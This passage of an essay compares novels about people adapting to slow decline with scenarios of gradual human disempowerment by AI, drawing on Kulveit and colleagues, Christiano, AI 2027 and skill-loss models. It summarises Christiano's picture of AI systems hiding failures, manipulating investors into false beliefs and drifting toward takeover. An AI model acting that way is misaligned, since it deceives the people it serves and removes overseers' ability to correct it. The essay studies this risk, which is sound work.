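Lessing also traces the change through the word "it". The narrator says she will begin her account before anyone was talking about "it", when things were merely bad. She hears a large difference between "things are awful", which is a grumble, and "it is starting here too", which assumes that everybody knows what "it" is. Her neighbours never agree on a name or a starting date, but one day they find that they are all saying "it".

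Sometimes she describes things by the old baseline before correcting herself. She says that her block of flats, solidly built for people with money, stands on valuable soil, then changes this to "formerly valuable". She allows herself one real cigarette a day and can offer a visitor real tea, but she doesn't say what people usually smoke and drink instead.

Hardly anybody in the building is deceived. Weeks before the authorities announce rationing, the narrator meets an elderly couple dragging a sack of potatoes through the hall. She has her own supply, and they smile at each other's foresight. While saying good morning, she and another neighbour agree that they should prepare to leave the city, though they still have some months. They all carry on with their jobs and housekeeping, although little remains of what they took for granted ten years earlier. The narrator concludes that "there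 is nothing that people won't try to accommodate into 'ordinary life'."

Their behaviour has stayed the same while conditions have changed, and an observer might wrongly suppose that they had noticed nothing. Daymond, in *Areas of the Mind*, calls the narrator's flat a fortress for the old decencies and connects it with Lessing's stories about white settlers in southern Africa. One settler clings to the memory of a pie made with real English gooseberries. Another, Lucy Grange, keeps up her city tastes in books and music on a remote farm, which makes her vulnerable to a travelling salesman who pretends to share them. Daymond notes that many of these people had despised England when they left it. They now remember it as better than it was. An old baseline can therefore drift upwards as well as down, and someone who refuses to give it up may be defending a standard that never quite existed.

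Lessing leaves readers less to discover for themselves than Womack does. Her narrator says outright that people can get used to anything, while Womack's readers have to work this out from a missing news item. Lessing's ending also lets the main characters escape the problem. Throughout the book the narrator has been able to pass through her living-room wall into another set of rooms, and finally the wall opens and the main characters walk out of the dying city.

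### When the memory goes first

In Yoko Ogawa's *The Memory Police* (published in Japanese in 1994 and in Stephen Snyder's English translation in 2019), kinds of things disappear one after another from an unnamed island, and most people lose all memory of each one.

*Ian Mond Reviews The Memory Police by Yoko Ogawa* (Mond, 2019) quotes a passage in which the narrator, a novelist, sees a small brown creature high in the sky, with what looks like a tuft of white feathers on its breast. She starts to wonder whether it is one of those she used to watch with her father, then realises that everything she knew about birds has gone, including what the word means. A narrator who had lost birds completely couldn't report losing them, so Ogawa lets her keep the word without its meaning.

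In Ogawa's novel, the bird is still flying when its disappearance begins. LitCharts' *The Memory Police* explains that a disappearance starts in the mind, and that people afterwards burn the object or throw it in the river. In Pauly's account of fisheries, the fish went first and knowledge of them followed. Ogawa's reversal of that order sounds like pure fantasy, but losing the object after it has lost its meaning is realistic enough, because people rarely protect something that means nothing to them.

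The narrator's mother, who remembers the lost things, tells her as a child not to be afraid. "It doesn't hurt, and you won't even be particularly sad," she says in the opening chapter, which the bookseller Waterstones has published. She is right about the islanders, who neither grieve nor commemorate, according to The Booker Prizes' *Reading guide*. The early losses are things they can do without, such as hats and ribbons. The later ones include books, calendars and finally parts of the body, according to Similar to Books' *The Memory Police*. By then the islanders are used to losing things, and they treat each loss as one more disappearance.

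Real personal amnesia is less clear-cut than the forgetting in Ogawa's *The Memory Police*. The Yorkshire villagers felt no gap in their memories, while Ogawa's islanders can feel a strange roughness in the air on the morning of a disappearance, and each loss is a public event with a known date. The Memory Police also supervise the destruction and hunt down the few people who still remember. People ordinarily forget without being forced to, so as a picture of how baselines shift, the novel exaggerates the role of force.

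Yoko Ogawa's *The Memory Police* shows how little a witness can do. The narrator hides her editor, R, who forgets nothing, in a secret room that Ogawa based on Anne Frank's. R can put a vanished object in her hand and tell her all about it, and she still feels almost nothing. Milner-Gulland's remedy of old photographs and specimens only works if people have some memory left to jog.

### Good reasons to stay

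*Prophet Song* (Lynch, 2023) follows Eilish Stack, a Dublin scientist, as the Irish government turns into a dictatorship. At the start, two officers from the new secret police come to her door asking for her husband, Larry, a trade unionist. After they leave, she feels that something has come into the house with them. She senses it beside her as she walks past two of her children fighting over the television remote. Her son asks her to put his programme back on. She closes the kitchen door, settles the baby and starts clearing the table.

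So Eilish notices the danger on the first evening, but she also has a table to clear. Publishers Weekly's review of *Prophet Song* describes her as in denial after Larry disappears and says she refuses to consider moving somewhere safer. In an interview with Publishers Weekly, *It Could Happen Here* (2023), Lynch instead describes a woman who makes one hard choice after another while coping with teenagers, an unplanned baby, a career and a father with dementia. The kitchen scene supports Lynch's account, because someone in denial would not feel the dread so quickly.

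Her mistake, if it is one, doesn't require forgetting. Suppose a family would lose 10 by leaving, counting work, money and the people they would abandon, and loses 2 with each new government measure. They always lose less by putting up with the next measure than by leaving. After six measures they have lost 12, more than they would have lost by leaving, but staying for the seventh still looks better because they compare the whole loss from leaving with only the next loss from staying.

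Leaving also becomes harder. Love (2025), in *"Prophet Song" by Paul Lynch*, notes that Eilish's father, Simon, suggests she take the children to Canada, where her sister lives, but there is a problem with the passports. Then the authorities call up her eldest son, who is seventeen, for national service. Simon is an unusual older witness because his memory is failing, yet he sees more clearly than his daughter whether the family should flee. He is also one of her reasons for staying, since she would have to leave him behind.

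Lynch writes in paragraphs that last a page or more and runs the dialogue into the narration, with no break between the officers, the remote control and the darkening garden. The novel has few pauses like those between diary entries, so readers feel how hard it would be for Eilish to stop and add up her losses. They can add them up for her only because they know from history what tends to follow the arrival of secret police. By the time she sets out for the coast, civil war has reached the city and some of her family are gone.

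### How people stop complaining in "The Machine Stops"

*The Machine Stops* (Forster, 1909) is a short story that covers the whole process of adapting to loss. People live underground, one to a room, and press buttons to get food, baths, music and conversation. Vashti lectures on the history of music to an audience she never meets. Her son, Kuno, lives on the other side of the earth.

In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops", people have lowered their standards before anything breaks. When Vashti's son Kuno calls, she can't be sure whether he looks sad, because the picture doesn't show subtle expressions. People decided long ago that it was "good enough". On the air-ship to visit him, she looks down at the Himalayas and asks what the white stuff in the cracks is, but the attendant has forgotten its name. The ship has many skylights because it was built when people still wanted to look out,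 and the passengers now insist on covering them.

In the years after the visit, people begin to worship the Machine openly, and the authorities abolish respirators, the masks that people need for visiting the surface. Nobody minds either change much. A few lecturers object to losing respirators, since they used to go up to study their subjects, but they soon find that a lecture on the sea is just as stimulating when they compile it from other lectures. One of them urges his audience to avoid first-hand ideas and to learn about the French Revolution through a chain of ten interpreters. The people who understood the whole Machine have died by now, and each of their successors knows only one part of it.

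Then small things start to go wrong. Vashti first notices odd gasping sighs that spoil the symphonies she listens to. She complains to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, which promises to fix the fault "shortly", and she is furious because things are always fixed at once. She threatens to go to the Central Committee, but learns that her complaint can reach it only through the committee she is complaining about. When she asks whether anyone else has complained, the Mending Apparatus committee refuses to answer. A friend of hers has begun to hear a jarring noise and can't tell whether it comes from the wall or from inside her own head. The rules prevent them both from finding out how common such annoyances are.

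"Time passed, and they resented the defects no longer," Forster writes, although nobody has repaired anything. Vashti now hears the sigh as part of the melody. Her idea of the piece has changed, and she might think something was missing if the Machine played it correctly. The same thing happens with mouldy artificial fruit, stinking bath water and a poetry machine whose rhymes have gone bad. In each case people complain bitterly, then give in, then forget, and the forgetting is personal amnesia in its plainest form. Forster gives the complaints more than a page of dialogue but reports the acceptance in a single paragraph. This makes the change easy to see, though he never shows how Vashti came to accept the defects.

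Next, people all over the world summon their beds and none appear. Nobody can get used to going without sleep, so the anger returns, along with rumours of sabotage. The committee then admits that the Mending Apparatus itself needs mending. Although this is by far the worst news yet, it calms everyone down. The lecturer says they should wait patiently for the apparatus to recover, because it has served them so well.

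The light dims until reading becomes difficult, and the air turns foul. Both later improve but never fully recover. Then, without warning, the communication system stops everywhere at once.

When no applause comes during Vashti's lecture, she supposes her friends are asleep. She remembers Kuno's warning that the Machine was stopping, and thinks that even if eternity were stopping, somebody would restart it "shortly", the committee's word that once enraged her. She also takes comfort that the air improved a little a few hours ago. She notices the silence only after all this. She has never heard the Machine's hum because it has been in her ears since birth. The shock of the silence kills thousands of people, and the rest die soon afterwards as the city breaks apart.

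### What Kuno knows

Kuno was born underground and has no memory of anything better, so he has to find the old baseline for himself. He begins by walking up and down a railway platform until he recovers the meaning of "near", a place he can get to quickly on his own feet. Then he reasons that the workmen who built the city still breathed the outer air and must have had ventilation shafts. He finds one behind the tiles of a tunnel, trains his arms for the climb and comes out in a grassy hollow in Wessex, where he sees low hills and a belt of mist. That night the Mending Apparatus, in the form of long white worms, drags him back down and seals the hole.

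In that episode, the apparatus finds and repairs a gap in a remote tunnel within hours. A few years later, it can't remove a sighing noise from a symphony. Readers can compare the two events and see the decline, but none of the characters makes the comparison.

When Kuno later tells his mother that the Machine is stopping and that he knows the signs, she laughs and repeats it to a friend. The friend asks whether he might mean the trouble with the music. "Oh no, of course not," Vashti says. The faulty music is evidence that he is right, but they treat it as a separate problem. Kuno doesn't help, because he doesn't say what the signs are, and the only remedy he has ever proposed is to tell people again and again what he saw in Wessex. He is easy to dismiss as mad. There may not be many more like him, since the authorities kill unusually strong infants at birth and have refused him permission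 to father a child.

If people had kept complaining about the music, the Machine would probably have failed anyway, because nobody understood it well enough to save it. A few people might have survived if they'd had respirators and some practice at living outside, where Kuno says he has met people. But they had given up their respirators years before the music went bad. They thought of that as progress, and objected to it less than they later objected to the music.

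### Strength, failure and how to stop

Susan Beth Pfeffer's *Life As We Knew It* (2006) is a teenager's diary of adapting to a disaster whose cause everybody knows. Miranda and her neighbours in Pennsylvania watch as an asteroid pushes the Moon closer to the Earth. Floods, volcanic ash and an early winter follow, and her family ends up living in one room around a wood stove, eating rationed tins. Miranda learns to be delighted by very little, and her delight looks much like that of the woman who was pleased with two hours of water. But Miranda knows which night normal life ended, so her baseline has not shifted even though she now expects less.

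| Work | Who remembers | What marks the change | Does a sudden event end it? | How adaptation looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Random Acts of Senseless Violence* | Lola, though she makes little of it | Her own language | No, she stops writing | It keeps her alive and makes her a killer |
| *The Memoirs of a Survivor* | Everyone | Quiet days become the exception | Yes, when the wall opens | Stubborn and decent, but it delays leaving |
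| *The Memory Police* | A hunted few | Whole kinds of things vanish | No, the losses reach the people themselves | Painless and ruinous |
| *Prophet Song* | Eilish and, unreliably, her father | Arrests, a call-up, passports | No, war closes in by stages | Devotion that keeps a family in danger |
| "The Machine Stops" | Nobody, though Kuno finds out | Music, fruit, water, verse, beds | Yes, in one day | Failure |
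| *Life As We Knew It* | Everyone | A single night | No, one starts it | Strength |

Adaptation looks like strength in Pfeffer's novel largely because no one can push the Moon back, so Miranda's family gives up nothing by getting used to the cold. Forster's characters, by contrast, could have kept their respirators, and Eilish could have left earlier, though that would have required a sacrifice she had good reason not to make. Lola is the hardest to judge. Boys surround and assault her soon after the move, and she might not have survived if she had stayed as gentle as she was in February, but she could have stopped changing where Iz and Jude did.

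A slow decline also gives a writer no obvious place to end. Forster ends with a sudden catastrophe and Lessing with a sudden miracle, which make satisfying last scenes but don't fit stories about gradual change. Womack ends when the diarist, Lola, stops writing. In her first week, Lola thought she would always know what she had done if she never gave up her diary. thrak reads her last entry as throwing off what remained of her old self. The diary stops on 10 July, so she has no later pages to compare with the early ones.

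## What people might come to accept as AI takes over decisions

The characters in these novels lose things they can see or count, such as water, safety and birds. In gradual disempowerment, people would lose influence, though they might have more of almost everything else. To judge whether their sense of normal could shift in the same way, it helps to know where people's influence comes from now and how AI could reduce it.

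### Why institutions have needed people

Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies, cultures and governments mostly provide what people want, although nothing guarantees this. People steer these institutions deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They also steer them without trying, because the institutions need their work, money and cooperation to run. Kulveit and colleagues think this unintended influence may matter more and is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

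The paper's example from the economy is coffee. Farmers, shippers and baristas supply it to earn money, and customers can pay for it because somebody wants their work too. In the United States, about 60% of GDP has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. If AI does the work more cheaply, most of the money no longer goes to workers, and companies have less reason to make what workers want. This can happen without anyone intending it. A company that keeps people in charge of every decision may lose business to a faster rival that doesn't. Young people also have less reason to train for a job that a machine may soon do, so some skills start to disappear before the machines arrive.

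Governments have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and Kulveit and colleagues cite historians and political scientists who think this need pushed states to educate their citizens and give them political rights. Countries funded by oil revenue suggest that a government can listen to its people less when it doesn't depend on taxing them. A government funded by taxes on AI companies might behave the same way. It could also use AI to replace the soldiers and police officers who might have refused an order.

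Ideas and customs have depended on people to pass them on, so a belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them. Once AI systems also write, recommend and repeat things, an idea can spread even if it harms the people who believe it.

People might try to use one institution to protect them from another, but this can move the problem elsewhere. Suppose a government taxes AI profits and pays everybody an income. The payments protect people's standard of living, but the government no longer relies on its citizens for support, so it has less to lose by ignoring them.

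Kulveit and colleagues describe a mild version of disempowerment, in which people stay rich, and a severe one, in which people struggle to afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. The mild version could turn into the severe one with little warning. In a simplified model they present, wages rise early in the transition and collapse before machines can do every task. Workers who judged the transition by their pay would think for the first few years that it was going very well.

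The argument may overstate how much people's treatment depends on being needed. Rich countries already spend heavily on pensioners, most of whom no longer work, which suggests that votes and a sense of obligation can secure support on their own. But pensioners are the parents of people who do work, and those people expect to be old one day. No country has yet had to decide how to treat a population in which hardly anyone's work is needed.

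### Going out with a whimper

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described an earlier version of this decline, which he called "going out with a whimper". He noted that machine learning works best on goals that people can measure quickly. For example, it is easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime, and easier to increase an investor's wealth on paper than her actual control over resources.

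At first, improving the measure also advances the real goal. As the systems pursuing the measure become more powerful, they improve it without advancing the goal. For example, the police make people feel safe, if necessary by hiding their failures and suppressing complaints. Investors who try to use their profits to change the world have advisers who manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded.

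For a while, people notice such problems and improve the measures. Later this becomes too complicated for them, much as nobody in Forster's story understands the whole Machine, so they hand over correcting the system too. Christiano thinks there may be no point at which everybody agrees that things have gone wrong. Many people vaguely sense that something is wrong, but people really are getting richer, and well-informed observers can reasonably disagree about whether the change is bad.

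Christiano assumes that AI systems will pursue something other than what people meant. Kulveit and colleagues make a weaker assumption, since they think people could lose influence even if every system did what its own user asked. But Christiano's version is harder to detect. Pauly could challenge a shifted baseline with old catch records and the story of the tuna in the mackerel nets. In Christiano's future, the records may be wrong as well, because the systems have learned to produce reassuring crime figures.

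### One person who takes good advice

Something similar could happen to one person. Suppose a bakery owner asks an AI assistant how much flour to order each week. At first she also makes her own estimate and compares the two. The assistant is usually a little closer, so she puts less effort into her estimate, and after some months she stops making one, though she still approves every order.

Each time the advice turns out well, she has more reason to take it again and less reason to work out the answer herself. With less practice, her own estimates would get worse, giving her another reason to rely on the assistant. The habit grows because the advice is good, since bad advice would make her check. Each week she decides, nearly always correctly, that the order isn't worth checking, without ever deciding to hand over the ordering altogether.

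Her own estimate was also her baseline for judging the assistant. Once she stops making estimates, an order that suits the flour merchant slightly better than it suits her would look to her like any other order.

There is some evidence that people lose skills this way. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) cite a year-long study of cancer specialists who became more productive with AI while their expertise gradually eroded. They criticize developers for training AI largely on what users prefer at the time, which is a poor predictor of whether those users will be more or less capable a year later.

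The habit of leaving decisions to AI is much more plausible than lasting harm from it. A baker who no longer worries about flour may use the time to make better bread. Even if every baker did the same, this wouldn't amount to gradual disempowerment, which also requires companies and governments to stop needing people like her.

### What corresponds to the fish

In Pauly's example, the number of fish in the sea declines. For AI, the equivalent could be how much the outcome would change if people wanted something different. This is a better measure than the number of decisions people still make, because a minister who signs a hundred documents without reading them has made a hundred decisions but may have influenced nothing. Somebody who leaves everything to an agent she can overrule and dismiss may also lose very little influence, even though she makes few decisions herself.

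A simple formula shows why this is hard to see:

$$y = \lambda h + (1-\lambda)\,a$$

Here $h$ is what people want, $y$ is what they get, and $a$ is what they would get with no influence. Their influence, $\lambda$, runs from 0 to 1. Suppose the people of a town want 10 hectares of parks, and the AI systems that plan the town would provide 10 anyway. They get 10 hectares whether their influence is 0.9 or 0.1. If they later want 30, they get 28 hectares with an influence of 0.9 but only 12 with an influence of 0.1.

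People can lose nearly all their influence without noticing, as long as the systems around them happen to provide what they want. A fisherman tests the stock every time he casts a net, but people test their influence only when they ask for something they wouldn't otherwise get. Christiano imagines military leaders who discover they have lost control when they give an order and it is ignored.

People's wishes can also change. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that culture shapes what people want as well as reflecting it. If AI systems do much of the shaping, $h$ may drift towards $a$, leaving people content with 10 hectares because they no longer like parks very much. This goes further than a lowered baseline, which makes people expect less but might still leave them delighted to get more.

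There is also no obvious starting point for measuring the loss of human control. A biologist can at least imagine a sea that nobody has fished, but Kulveit and colleagues concede that they lack outside reference points for many of the institutions they want to measure. People have never had full control over an economy or a state, and most had far less two centuries ago than they have today, so a story of decline would have to start from a fairly recent high point.

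Nobody can observe $\lambda$ directly, so people would have to rely on indirect measures. Kulveit and colleagues propose several for the economy and culture, and their account of the state implies others.

| | What people could count | What could look fine in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Labour's share of GDP; the share of major company decisions made mainly by AI | Growth, full shops and, for a time, wages |
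| Culture | The share of widely read or watched work made mainly by people | More art and music than ever |
| State | The share of revenue from taxes on people's work; the share of laws drafted by AI | Elections, low crime and quick public services |

Kulveit and colleagues compare cultural disempowerment by AI with the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America. In some ways these peoples' cultures are more vibrant than ever, and modern tools let their artists reach a wider audience, but the peoples themselves remain marginal within the states around them. The quantity and quality of their art would therefore be a misleading measure of their position.

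### How quickly normal could reset

Some of these numbers could change very fast. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published by the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, estimates that the company's model Claude was leading 26% of its research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind the estimate, and people supervised the work. The figure also depends on what counts as leading, a word that Campbell (2026) puts in quotation marks in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. The estimate is useful here only as an example of speed, because an AI company is bound to be ahead of most other workplaces, and employees who supervise Claude's work haven't necessarily lost influence over it.

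If the share rose evenly, a researcher who compared August with July would have seen a rise of about four percentage points, and one who compared August with February would have seen a rise of about 25. A researcher who joined the company in August would have started with 26% as the baseline.

One human generation takes decades to replace another, so at anything like this speed, most of the change would be over before generational amnesia could play much part in it. Nearly every adult alive in 2026 remembers making decisions without a chatbot. If people's sense of what is normal is to shift in time to matter, it will first have to shift within their own lives. Generational amnesia would come later, and might explain why nobody tried to get the lost influence back.

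A person's baseline may not move fast enough, though. The people who tweeted about the weather seemed to take about two years to start treating new temperatures as normal. If AI's share of decisions rose by four percentage points a month, it would go from zero to 100% in about the same time. People whose baselines moved that slowly would notice almost the whole change, and the comparison with fish stocks would fail.

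One possible answer is that people may get used to things through repetition more than through the passage of time. Summer comes once a year, but someone who consults an assistant ten times a day uses it more often in two weeks than she will experience summers in her life, so she might get used to it within weeks. We can't tell from the tweets whether this is true. The other possible answer is that people may notice the conspicuous changes in what AI can do without noticing any change in their own influence, which they rarely test. They could be astonished by a new model every few months and still think they were as much in charge as before.

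The slow phase might also be too short to matter. Christiano, replying to comments on his essay, wrote that it "could be pretty brief" to an onlooker, and that an open takeover might follow within about a year. Carl Shulman, a commenter, doubted that the middle stage was stable. He thought that people who had fairly trustworthy AI would use it to undo the manipulation, and that people who could no longer undo it would soon lose nearly all control. If either is right, hardly anyone will have years to adjust.

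### Who would remember

A "generation" can be much shorter than a human one. Pauly measured generations by the careers of fisheries scientists. In an office where most people stay for three years, the staff could lose the ability to do the work without AI in little more than that time. The new employees would all have been adults before the change and would remember a world without AI, but they would never have done that job in it.

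Older people might be well placed to notice what changes as AI takes over decisions, but younger people could easily dismiss their objections as a failure to understand AI. In *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence*, Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan (2026) hypothesize that older adults may come to AI with a more settled distinction between persons and machines, while younger people, who grew up with talking software, have less to adjust to. Their hypothesis concerns how disorienting people find AI, not how much influence they have. They also cite surveys in which some older groups use AI less and are more uncertain or afraid of it, which would make their objections easier to dismiss.

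Any witness's account would also be limited. A retired official could describe drafting her own letters and arguing with colleagues about a decision, but she would find it much harder to say how often the arguments changed the result.

### When handing over a decision is a gain

A baseline that falls without anyone minding may simply be progress. People have always handed over work and decisions to tools and to one another, and have usually gained by it. Hardly anyone regrets being unable to do long division, and drivers who can't read a paper map still reach their destinations.

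Kulveit and colleagues reply that a calculator does the arithmetic but leaves a person to decide what to calculate and what to do with the answer. AI systems can increasingly make those decisions too. Workers displaced by earlier machines could move to more complicated tasks, but AI may take those as well. Its mistakes can also be harder to notice than those of older tools. A driver with an old map finds out when the road ends at a river, but the baker may never learn that her orders are slightly wrong.

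This is a good answer about calculators, but people also delegate general judgement to other people. Patients let doctors decide what is wrong with them, and clients let lawyers decide how to argue a case. This is fairly safe because they can go to somebody else, courts can punish negligence, and doctors and lawyers need their business. The danger in delegating to AI therefore depends less on how general the judgement is than on whether people can take the decision back and whether anyone still needs their consent.

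Heavy users of AI often say that they have more control over their lives than before. This was the effect participants reported most often in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu et al., 2026), a study that followed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore from April to June 2025 through diaries, interviews and visits to homes and offices. A parent in Singapore whose son is autistic had learned enough to question the clinicians. An American business owner kept using her chatbot even after it failed, ten hours before a meeting with investors, to produce a presentation it had said it would make. She felt that AI had helped her with much bigger things, such as escaping from a religious cult.

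These gains may well be real. But the researchers deliberately recruited people who already used AI every day, and several of the researchers work for Google, which makes a chatbot. They recorded how capable people felt, and they warn that feeling more capable may not lead to lasting ability. Three months would also be too short to reveal a slow loss of ability.

The participants had gained mostly in their own affairs. Fewer felt better able to deal with large systems and institutions, and a German participant whom the researchers call Elsa felt powerless over what AI would do to society. "I can't stop it," she said. A person can gain influence over her own daily life while people in general lose influence over everything else. Some private gains also cancel each other out. One American used AI to analyse an interviewer's personality and plan a job interview around it. If every candidate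 did this, none would have a better chance of getting the job, but any who stopped would be worse off.

The participants don't fit the idea of a shifting baseline very well either, because many of them worried that they were losing abilities. Travis, an American who used AI for data analysis, caught himself about to ask a chatbot for a simple sum and told himself to do it in his head because he was "getting dumb". He remembers that he used to do sums in his head, so he has neither kind of amnesia. He is more like Eilish Stack, who senses the danger at once but carries on clearing the table.

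### A threshold in lost skill

A baseline shifts most easily when the decline is gradual. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, predict something more abrupt. Their model follows a person's skill, $H$, and the share of tasks that the person delegates to AI, $D$, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = \alpha (H+\varepsilon)(1-H)(1-D) - \beta H D$$

The first term represents learning. Learning requires practice, so the term shrinks as $D$ rises. Learning also requires some existing skill, though the small number $\varepsilon$ allows a very slow recovery from almost none. The second term represents forgetting, at a rate $\beta$. In another equation, people delegate more when the AI's ability, $K$, exceeds their own and when the people around them delegate.

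On this scale, an AI with a $K$ of 1 matches a human expert. In the simulations, people kept more than 80% of their skill as long as $K$ stayed below 0.80. They kept 59% at 0.85, 16% at 0.90 and less than 5% at 0.95. People delegate more to a better AI, so they practise less and fall further behind it, which leads them to delegate even more.

If this is right, people don't slide gently into dependence. However, the sharp drop appears when the researchers plot skill against the ability of the AI, and what people would experience depends on how quickly they forget. When somebody delegates everything, $D$ is 1 and the equation becomes

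$$\frac{dH}{dt} = -\beta H$$

Skill then halves every $\ln 2/\beta$. At the rates Park and colleagues fitted to earlier studies, halving takes about eight months for doctors who look for growths during a colonoscopy, six years for people finding their way without GPS, and 29 years for airline pilots keeping track of a flight. AI could cross the threshold in a single year, but a pilot might lose the skill slowly over the rest of her career and experience the collapse as incremental.

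The threshold could even make the decline harder to notice. While an AI is below it, people learn from experience that they can delegate safely, as they did with calculators, which Park and colleagues place in the safe range. They would have no particular reason to change their minds as the AI passed the threshold.

The numbers are less reliable than the general idea. Park and colleagues fitted each of these rates to a single measurement, which a curve with one adjustable rate can always match. For pilots, they treated a 38% failure rate on certain tasks as though the average pilot had lost 38% of the skill. They also tested the model on mathematics scores from 15 countries, using internet adoption to represent delegation, though the scores could have fallen for many other reasons. Their estimate of $K$ from exams and other benchmarks already puts GPT-4 at 0.86 in March 2023. Either the world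 passed the threshold more than three years ago, or exam scores are a poor guide to what people will delegate.

In the simulations, people who did 20% of their tasks without AI kept 92% more skill than they otherwise would have. Occasional AI failures also helped, because they forced people to practise. The baker might be better off if her assistant stopped working for a few days every month. But this would only protect her skill, and a population could keep all its skills and still lose its influence if nobody needed to employ people.

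### People who object

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in accounts like that of Kulveit and colleagues, society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, and feedback only makes things worse. Real people interpret what is happening to them, form movements and provoke countermovements. They become attached to some AI systems and resist others, and countries respond differently. Jedlička also thinks the expectation of advanced AI could cause social upheaval before the AI arrives, much as a rumour can ruin a sound bank by making its customers rush to withdraw their money.

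The objection also shows a weakness in the comparison with fisheries. Fish have no say in how many of them people catch, but in gradual disempowerment the people losing influence are also the ones who would have to accept the loss, and at the start they still have plenty of influence they could use to refuse.

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to weaken resistance, because companies and states that hold back will fall behind those that don't. Christiano also expects popular movements for reform, though he thinks they will generally be badly directed. Jedlička cites the historian Alex Roland's image of technology as opening a door that people decide whether to walk through. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that a company that holds back may not survive for long. But they don't show that competition must always overcome resistance, and governments can sometimes agree to hold back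 together.

People are most likely to resist when they feel that somebody is taking a freedom away from them. The shifting baseline suggests that resistance will be strongest where a change is sudden and there is somebody to blame, and weakest where people approve each step themselves. If a government replaced its judges with AI overnight, people would protest. But if judges began by using AI to draft their rulings, and corrected slightly fewer of the drafts each year, nobody would lose anything on any particular day. At the pace Anthropic's figures imply, many changes would be sudden, and people would have a better chance of noticing them than Pauly's scientists had of noticing the decline in fish.

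## Writing AI disempowerment as ordinary life

People who imagine how AI might take over decisions mostly write future histories. They report facts such as the number of robots in 2035 but seldom describe daily life. A few short stories do describe it, but leave out who is running the country. A writer who wants readers to see people losing influence while living pleasant lives needs to show both daily life and who holds power.

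### Histories, a race and a love story

The fullest story of slow disempowerment is L Rudolf L's *A History of the Future, 2025-2040* (2025), a long scenario first published in three parts on a blog. In it, researchers learn to control the goals of AI systems in time, but people still lose their influence. The narrator is an impersonal historian who writes in the present tense and knows what is happening inside OpenAI, the Chinese Communist Party and the American plumbing trade.

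L describes several shifts in what people find normal. When AI agents start writing most software in 2026, consumers feel "a few weeks of wonder and whiplash" and then get used to it. By the end of the decade, office workers hold a morning meeting, check on the AIs, and approve whatever the law or a contract requires a person to approve. Many quietly feel guilty about doing so little. When a reader complained that AI progress seemed to slow down mysteriously around 2030, L replied that the systems had kept getting cleverer, but people didn't notice because hardly anything depended on raw intelligence by then.

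L shows the change mostly through numbers, nearly all of which rise. Robots do the work of about a billion people in 2035 and 4.5 trillion in 2040, when world manufacturing output is worth over a thousand times its 2025 value. These figures measure what the machines do, and L gives few for what people can still decide, so readers have to rely on the historian's statement that by 2040 people make "almost no meaningful decisions about the trajectory of the world".

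The scenario never describes anyone's ordinary day for more than a paragraph. The closest it comes is Joe Smith of Prescott, Arizona, who takes out a government loan, buys ten plumbing robots and sells their services to his neighbours. He is officially a small businessman, but he has little to do because the robots do the plumbing and an AI does the accounts. He would make a good diarist, but L uses him only to explain a law.

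*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of omniscient narrator to describe a race. An invented American company, OpenBrain, uses each AI model to help build the next one faster, while China tries to catch up. In mid-2026 China's leader commits the country to the race. Its spies may get only one chance to steal an OpenBrain model, so the leadership has to decide whether to take the current one or wait for a better one. The choice can be right or wrong, and everyone involved knows it matters. The story has two endings, "race" and "slowdown", which branch from roughly the same premises. Ordinary people appear mainly as groups, such as the ten thousand who protest in Washington and the junior programmers who struggle to find work.

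In 2026 the same team, the AI Futures Project, published its next scenario, *AI 2040*, which covers more years but still depends on big decisions. In this scenario, which the team calls a recommendation, the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the team had wanted the earlier scenario to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail. A detailed forecast lets people work through a specific possibility, but it is less likely to come true than a vague one. If a story depends on six independent details, each 80% likely, the chance that all six come true is only about 26% (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). A diary consists almost entirely of details, so nobody should read one as a forecast.

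Other scenarios also keep a historian's distance. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* mentions that universities begin testing AI teaching assistants, then moves straight to the mistakes AI models make in physics. Oesterle's *Living with Artificial Intelligence* sets out to describe thirty years "from a human perspective", but opens with the dates by which machines will do half of all work (2035) and all of it (2050).

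Ngo's *The Gentle Romance* does follow one person through his days. A lonely programmer leaves the AI assistant in his new glasses switched off for months, because the thought of it watching him makes him shudder. He finally turns it on because every app has a different AI and he is tired of dealing with them. After that, each new step bothers him only briefly. When a friend shows him a feed of coloured shapes that she reads instead of text, he asks whether it might contain subliminal messages, then goes home and tries it. He resents the voice that predicts what he will think after longer reflection, but in time it becomes "just another part of his mind". Eventually he and his wife let their bodies die in hospital and live on as software, and he "barely feels the transition".

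Ngo understandably presents this as a gain. The man has made friends, stopped calling himself an idiot and married a woman he would once have been too frightened to call. After the couple merge into a single mind, they serve as the older witness, but they remember worse conditions instead of better ones, and tell their children, "You don't know how good you have it." Ngo gives no dates and says very little about who governs, so readers see the man's sense of normal change greatly without learning whether people in general have lost anything.

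On a much smaller scale, *Moira's Day Off*, which won a contest on Reedsy, a website for writers, begins with the narrator asking aloud, "Sandwiches or Thai?" Nobody answers, because Moira, the AI assistant who would normally have recommended spinach, is away for her annual maintenance, a day that most people in this world sleep through. The habit of asking shows how completely the narrator relies on Moira to choose lunch, but it would take more to show that a society had handed over something important.

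### Six years in a housing office

The diary below is an invented example. Denise works for a council in the north of England and decides how urgently families on the waiting list need a home. On the first Friday of every March, she fills in her appraisal form.

> *5 March 2027.* I still decide 40 cases a week. The new system started on Monday. It doesn't decide anything, but it cuts the medical letters down to half a page, so for once I haven't brought the folder home. I have Saturday free and don't know what to do with it.

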